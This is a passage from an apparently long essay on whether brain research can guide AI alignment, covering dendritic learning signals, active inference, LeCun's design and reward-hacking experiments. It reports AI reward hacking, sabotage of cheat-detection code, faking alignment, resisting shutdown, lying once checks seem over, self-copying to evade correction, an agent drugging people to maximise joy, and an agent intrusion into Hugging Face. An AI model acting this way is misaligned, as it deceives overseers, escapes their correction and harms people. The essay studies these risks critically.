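Backpropagation gives each neuron its own correction, whereas dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. Researchers need to know what each neuron should be doing to test whether the cortex also sends individual signals, and they don't know this in ordinary tasks. Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT avoided this problem by deciding what each neuron should do.

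In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the activity of two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to control the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached the target. Six mice learned to do this, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

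The researchers compared the activity in each neuron's apical dendrite with the activity near its cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in the helpful neurons and weak in the unhelpful ones. When it was moving away, the reverse was true. A single signal sent to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that dampen the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

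Harnett calls the finding, which Nature published in February 2026, the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals*). Scheib et al. (2026) also found that dendrites and cell bodies carry different information about a task while an animal learns it.

The result makes something like backpropagation in the brain more plausible. However, the signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Dampening the dendrites also made the neurons less active overall, which might itself have disrupted learning. Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals drive learning and how far they simply help to perform the task.

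### Byrnes's case for ignoring the learning rule

Byrnes thinks the details of the brain's learning algorithms would help engineers make AI powerful but do very little to make it safe. He wishes people would stop investigating them until safety research has made much more progress.

His own theory requires only a simple learning rule. A Thought Assessor can learn with a single layer of adjustable connections, so it needs only the formula for a, which uses information available at the synapse. How the brain's synapses learn affects his warning no more than the dispute over dopamine did.

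His plan to copy human social drives is less secure. Suppose an AI has learned to expect a reward of 1 for flattering people and 1 for helping them. It then does both at once, and its trainers reward only the help. This matches the bear's lesson, with flattery in place of the sound and help in place of the smell. After one lesson, the reward the AI expects for helping falls from 1 to 0.80 with backpropagation and to 0.93 with prospective configuration.

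As in the example of smiles and relief, the difference disappears with practice unless the AI acts on the lower value in the meantime. Prospective configuration also protects only the values the trainers are rewarding at the time. If the AI had learned through the same hidden neuron to value comforting people, and nobody needed comfort that day, this value would fall to 0.80 with one rule and 0.83 with the other.

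Learning rules could differ more in how much learning in one situation changes behavior in another. In another experiment that Song and colleagues simulated, people moved a stick while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. When the push that had gone with blue then came with red, people changed how they moved the next time they saw blue. They seem to have inferred a hidden situation from the push and learned about that situation. Only prospective configuration reproduced this behavior in the simulations.

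An AI that learns in this way could infer from a penalty for lying that honesty leads to better outcomes, or that someone is currently checking. If it infers the second, it might start lying again once the checks seem to be over. A network trained by backpropagation could learn the same thing, so this isn't an argument for either learning rule. But it shows that rewards and penalties don't determine what a learner will conclude from them.

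Mineault and colleagues warn that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, and that researchers who bet heavily on what the brain computes may miss crucial details of how it does so. Byrnes could answer that engineers can train the same AI with several learning rules and compare the resulting values, without knowing which rule the brain uses. That is a good answer for someone who invents a reward function and tests it. It is not enough for someone who trusts a reward function because it makes people kind, since an AI with a different learning rule may generalise differently from people. Byrnes's claim is therefore too strong for his plan, although it holds for his warning. He could still be right that publishing the brain's learning rule would do more for AI's power than for its safety.

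### Active inference

Some alignment proposals start from a specific theory of how brains learn and act. The best known of these theories is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the mid-2000s. In this theory, the brain uses a model to predict what it will sense. It tries to keep its predictions accurate, either by revising the model or by acting to make the world fit it. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the room is cold, or put on a coat.

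Goals are therefore a kind of expectation. The surprise of an observation is:

surprise = −log(probability of the observation under the model)

If Maya's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold, the surprise is about 0.1 when she is warm and 2.3 when she is cold, so she acts to stay warm. Calculating surprise exactly is usually too hard, so in this theory the brain instead minimises variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

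To choose between plans, an agent compares their expected free energy:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the agent's predicted outcomes differ from its preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how little its observations would reveal. An agent in a dark room would often turn on the light, because seeing more reduces ambiguity. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that such agents are easier to understand than ordinary neural networks, since they represent beliefs and preferences separately and show how uncertain they are.

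### Alignment through shared or inferred models

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, imagine networks of people and AI systems that share parts of their models of the world. They propose a common language for exchanging beliefs and expect shared models to lead to shared goals. But two companies can agree on every fact about a market while each tries to ruin the other. The proposal supports alignment only if the members also share preferences, and people don't all have the same preferences.

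*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Friston, 2024) proposes that an AI infer each person's model and then act to fulfil the preferences in it. The paper defines a person's well-being as the log probability of their experiences under their own model, and harm as the negative of that. In the example above, Maya's harm from being cold is 2.3.

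They use this definition to sketch how an AI could follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. An AI that strongly prefers people to suffer little harm would follow the first law, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. It would learn to obey orders, because disobedience surprises people, and to protect itself, because it can't help anyone if it no longer exists. Minimizing expected free energy should also make it cautious, so that it asks questions before it acts.

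Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that understands people well could use that understanding to manipulate them. Even a benevolent AI might deceive people for their own good, or disobey an explicit order if it judged that the person would be better off. Nobody has yet built agents that can learn other agents' models in the way the proposal requires.

The definition of well-being is a more basic problem. A prisoner who expects a beating every morning is not surprised by one, though it still harms him. Defenders can reply that the relevant model contains what the prisoner prefers as well as what he expects. But in this framework agents can learn their preferences from experience, so years of misery might lower the standard by which the AI measures harm, and the AI could then reduce measured harm by teaching people to expect less.

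### Predictive coding in the cortex

Predictive coding is the main theory of how the cortex could carry out such inference. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. Separate neurons calculate the errors in these predictions, and only the errors travel upwards.

The best evidence is that neurons respond when something violates an expectation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* notes that researchers have reported such responses in many species. For instance, Georg Keller and colleagues (2012) had mice run through a virtual tunnel and sometimes froze the scenery. Some neurons in the visual cortex fired strongly when this happened, and much less when a mouse at rest watched the same images. However, backpropagation models with error neurons can also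 explain such responses.

Neurons also respond less to a stimulus that has just appeared, which can look like prediction. Jacob Westerberg and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects by showing mice and monkeys series of four pictures in which the last usually differed from the rest. Four identical pictures were therefore unexpected, although the last one was nothing new. Neurons in higher areas of the cortex responded to this unexpected repetition, but those in early visual areas did not, contrary to what standard predictive coding suggests.

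O'Reilly objects that neurons in the cortex are too densely interconnected to keep predictions, outcomes and errors in separate channels. He adds that higher areas clearly represent what an animal is looking at, which is hard to explain if they receive only errors. Supporters of separate error neurons can answer that each area rebuilds a picture of the world from the errors it gets. O'Reilly promotes a rival theory, but he accepts that the cortex learns by predicting what comes next. That weaker claim is much better supported than the claim about separate error neurons.

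### A principle that fits everything

Active inference doesn't depend on error neurons. Its supporters derive it from the free-energy principle, which holds that anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it were gathering evidence for a model of its surroundings. Friston and colleagues apply this principle to everything "from rocks to rockstars". Its starting point is that a system's most likely behaviour is whatever best fits a model of how that system is likely to behave, which Da Costa and colleagues call a tautology.

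Critics object that no observation could refute Friston's free energy principle. Friston agrees, and in a 2018 interview he compared it to a principle of physics that scientists use to derive testable theories. This is a fair defence of it as mathematics, but it means the principle can't provide evidence for an alignment proposal. It describes a nurse and a torturer equally well, so it gives no reason to expect an AI built on it to resemble the nurse.

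The proposals therefore have to succeed as engineering, and part of the engineering works. Da Costa and colleagues point to AXIOM, a program based on active inference that learned simple arcade games within 10,000 steps, far fewer than standard methods need. Like DQN, it doesn't depend on the biology that inspired it. But AXIOM only has to model the objects in a game, so its success isn't evidence that an AI could work out what people want.

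That harder task depends on the claim that people's preferences are part of the models they use to predict the world. A smoker may be sure she will smoke tomorrow and wish she wouldn't. If Byrnes is right, her wish comes from innate rewards and what she has learned from them, and even a perfect copy of her predictions would leave it out. An AI could represent her preferences separately, as active inference allows, but it would have to infer them from what she does and says, and would face the same ambiguity as inverse reinforcement learning.

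## Do findings about brains apply to AI systems built differently?

A brain-based alignment proposal could fail even if neuroscientists settled every dispute about the cortex, dopamine and social drives in its favour. Most of these proposals also assume that we can learn something about AI systems capable enough to do great harm with the wrong goals from how people come to value things. If such systems acquire their goals differently, even a correct account of human kindness may be of little use to the people who build them.

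This premise limits how much neuroscience can help. If a proposal assumes that the first dangerous AI will be brain-like, and there is only a 30% chance of that, the chance that all its premises are true cannot exceed 30%, however much we learn about the brain.

### The sceptics' case

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which developers train in two main stages. In pretraining, a network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and learns to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as fixing a bug. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

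A newborn baby starts with drives and hardly any knowledge. By the time a language model starts reinforcement learning, it has trained on more text about shame than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it has never been hungry or lonely. Sceptics therefore see little reason to expect a theory of how babies become kind adults to apply to language models.

Recent neuroscience also contributed little to these systems. Marblestone recalls in Asterisk that by about 2020 many AI researchers had accepted Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with huge amounts of computing power and data had beaten hand-crafted designs, including those inspired by the brain.

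The sceptics' case has become stronger as language models have improved. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists software tasks that would take a professional a full day, breakthroughs on famous mathematical problems, and Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi (2026) wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. If they do, and they are language models, the most important AI will not be brain-like.

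In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says that the good behaviour of language models is no evidence about brain-like AGI, because the two are "profoundly different algorithm classes". For the same reason, evidence about brain-like systems may not carry over to language models, which is one of the sceptics' best arguments.

### Byrnes's defence in 2026

Byrnes replies that language models will not be the systems that matter most. He knows this is a minority view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

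His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, starts from a question about any AI that can found companies or invent new sciences. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Such an AI can't succeed by acting at random, so how does it find actions that work? Byrnes thinks there are only two answers in practice:

- The AI imitates people. A language model learns to predict what a skilled person would write, and then writes it.
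- The AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls this consequentialism.

Imitation is fairly safe, since most of the people being imitated aren't ruthless. But Byrnes thinks it can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Humanity invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy. An AI that could do the same would need consequentialism, which he thinks would make it ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent this. He expects a new kind of AI to reach that ability first, but says his warning would barely change if modified language models did so instead.

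In March, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* made a narrower argument about learning. Byrnes imagines a program that learns an Atari game over a million rounds by changing its weights. A network like a language model watches and learns to predict each move. Researchers then freeze the network's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks the network can't reproduce the program's improvement, because the program improved by changing its weights and the network would have to match that with its weights fixed.

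Byrnes gives a second example in the comments. Suppose researchers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then let it consult textbooks on the subject while it works. He predicts that it would fail to extend the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model has to make sense of everything again each time it produces a word. A human student would take weeks to learn the material, but her brain would change as she read.

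One commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself, and that reinforcement learning could train it to make them useful later. Byrnes answered that these notes only add pages to the textbook. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires this kind of learning, since researchers can still do so much with existing concepts. If so, language models might do the research that produces a brain-like AGI, and people would have to align the language models first.

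Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. As evidence for his prediction, Byrnes said in March that mathematicians seemed to agree language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. AI systems have solved several famous problems since then, which weakens his case, although a proof can combine old concepts in a new way. He needs to say in advance what would count as a new concept, because otherwise he could describe any achievement as a recombination of old ones.

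Other researchers expect that language models will overcome this limitation or won't need to. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good memory systems can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for updating the weights may be available soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agrees with Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier to solve than it seems.

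On 4 December 2026, Byrnes (2026) repeated his view in *My AGI safety research* that the learning algorithm centred on the cortex is different from language models and more powerful. In January, he had guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, though he allowed that it could come earlier or later than that.

Even if he is right, the new design need not be far off. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that what matters is how much of a new paradigm AGI requires. A system could differ from today's models in one important respect and still share most of their history. This also complicates Byrnes's plan, because a system that learns continually but starts from a pretrained language model would be only partly brain-like.

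### LeCun's hard-wired drives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also expects a new design. He calls language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), and left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding, but describes current world models as brittle.

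LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A world model predicts what will happen if the agent acts in a certain way. A fixed module, which learning can't change, gives each predicted situation a cost, much as pain or hunger would. A trainable critic estimates the costs that will come later. The agent then chooses the plan with the lowest total:

cost of plan = built-in costs of the predicted situations + critic's estimate of later costs

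Marblestone notes that this overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain. The world model does the job of the cortex, the fixed module does the job of the Steering Subsystem, and the critic resembles a Thought Assessor.

One drive LeCun suggests building in would make the agent feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. Suppose the agent simply chooses the action that it predicts will produce the most joy. If, to use invented numbers, it predicts a joy of 0.6 from cooking dinner for a family and 0.9 from secretly drugging them, it drugs them. Byrnes uses a similar example of forcible drugging to show how a planner can turn a kind-sounding objective into a ruthless one.

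LeCun proposes adding further built-in costs as guardrails. A cost of 1 for drugging people without their consent would raise the total for that plan to 0.1, so the agent would cook dinner instead. But the fixed module would then have to recognise consent in a world model that the agent has learned. Maya's brain faces the same problem with Helen's frown, and hard-wiring the module doesn't solve it.

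LeCun's design doesn't depend on any particular claim about the brain, because engineers would choose the drives themselves. But if they build it, they will have a learner with a slot for innate drives, and Byrnes's research on human drives will become much more relevant.

### Reward design in language models

The problem of choosing rewards may arise in language models before anyone builds an AI system with a new design. A commenter on Byrnes's February post pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so their abilities may not keep coming mainly from imitation. Byrnes cites several papers from 2025 that play down reinforcement learning's contribution, but such evidence quickly goes out of date. He also wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* that many reasons for feeling good about current language models were becoming less applicable.

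Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, an early system that combined imitation with a search for high scores. A language model writes programs, and an evolutionary process keeps the ones that do best on a mathematical problem. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them.

Reinforcement learning works differently in a pretrained model than in a learner that starts with nothing. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training then has this effect:

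probability after training ∝ probability before × e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose β is 0.2, and a program gives a reward of 1 whenever a model's code passes some tests, whether the model solved the problem or cheated:

| Attempt | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 20% | 92.9% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
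| Cheats | 1% | 4.6% | 1% | 56.6% |
| Fails | 79% | 2.5% | 98.9% | 37.7% |

The reward is the same in both tasks, but the model mostly learns to solve one and to cheat on the other. A reward function copied from people could likewise affect a language model very differently from a baby, because the model starts out having already learned many behaviours from human text.

Developers usually deal with such problems by watching what a model does, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes agrees that this works today. He expects this approach to fail once an AI plans well enough to foresee that its developers will change it, because the AI could then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. His argument depends on the AI planning towards a goal, but the AI need not have anything like a cortex.

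In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Fortune that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed containment (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Byrnes could accept that the agents were doing what they had been asked to do, because he fears systems that pursue their assigned goals by means nobody intended. LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable". Better containment might well have stopped this one, but that wouldn't show whether it could hold a much more capable system.

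### What models learn from flawed rewards

Shard theory predicts that values form around whatever led to reward. Researchers can test this by training language models with flawed rewards and seeing what else changes.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a code that signals success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these tricks worked.

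At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers came with private reasoning that included plans to appear better aligned than it was. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

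The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Cheating earned the same rewards in both cases, so the rewards alone can't explain what the model learned.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Mia Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread without using rewards. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an answer with keywords a grader was looking for. Afterwards, the model preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write its own reward function, it tended to give high scores for anything. It also sometimes encouraged users to harm others and tried to avoid being shut down.

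In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Alex Turner and colleagues prompted a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the remaining answers with the prompt removed. The model then cheated more often than before. Although the remaining answers were honest, the reasoning in them still dwelt on cheating, and the training reinforced that reasoning too.

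In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o so flattering with an update that it withdrew the update within days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery resembles the sycophancy that Byrnes expects from Approval Reward, but OpenAI had made several changes at once, and flattery does not prove that a model values approval.

The results support part of shard theory. Azarbal's experiment fits the theory's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. The Anthropic model behaved well in conversations but not as an agent, which fits the theory's emphasis on context. But a simple version of the theory, in which a model comes to value only what earned the reward, would not predict sabotage or explain why a sentence of permission made so much difference.

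A likely explanation is that the models had learned from human text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Training a model to cheat without permission may therefore have strengthened a wider pattern of bad behaviour, whereas training it to cheat with permission did not.

People make a similar distinction. Someone who regularly bluffs at poker doesn't usually become more likely to lie to their spouse. But this resemblance is weak evidence that brains and language models learn in the same way, because the models could have picked up the distinction from human writing. Older game-playing agents never saw any text, so they avoid this problem. They also exploited flaws in their rewards, but they understood too little about the world to develop anything like honesty or malice.

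Experiments on language models can therefore refute a claim about all learners, since one counterexample is enough. For example, the Anthropic experiment would count against the claim that learners always come to value only what they were rewarded for. Such experiments can also show that a mechanism is possible, but not that the brain uses it, just as a study of babies can't show what a model will learn from programming tests.

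### How much resemblance each proposal needs

| Proposal | What the AI must share with the brain | Can researchers test it on today's language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's plan to copy social drives | Learning from rewards that respond to learned concepts, and perhaps a similar starting state and learning rule | Only in part |
| Sutskever's argument | Use of the same circuits to model itself and others, with care as a result | Yes |
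| Shard theory applied to AI | Reinforcement that strengthens whatever preceded a reward | Yes |
| Byrnes's warning | A search for actions that achieve a goal, without human social drives | Increasingly |
| Training AI on brain recordings | Nothing in its design, but it must be able to learn from the recordings | Yes |
| Self-other overlap training | Nothing, as long as engineers can compare its internal representations | Yes |

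Byrnes's plan depends the most on AI resembling the brain, but engineers could try parts of it on language models. For example, they can train a small classifier to detect from a model's activations whether it is processing something about a person in distress. They could then use the classifier's output in a reward, much as Byrnes thinks the brain uses a Thought Assessor. The model might learn to fool the classifier instead of helping anyone, which would be useful to know before building a brain-like AGI.

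The hope behind shard theory, that good early values will last, may even suit today's language models better than brain-like AGI. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so any good values it has by then can't fade through further training. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning in the real world, where its reward function would gradually outweigh its early training, much as people drop childhood habits that no longer suit them. Language models that learn continually will have the same problem if developers build them.
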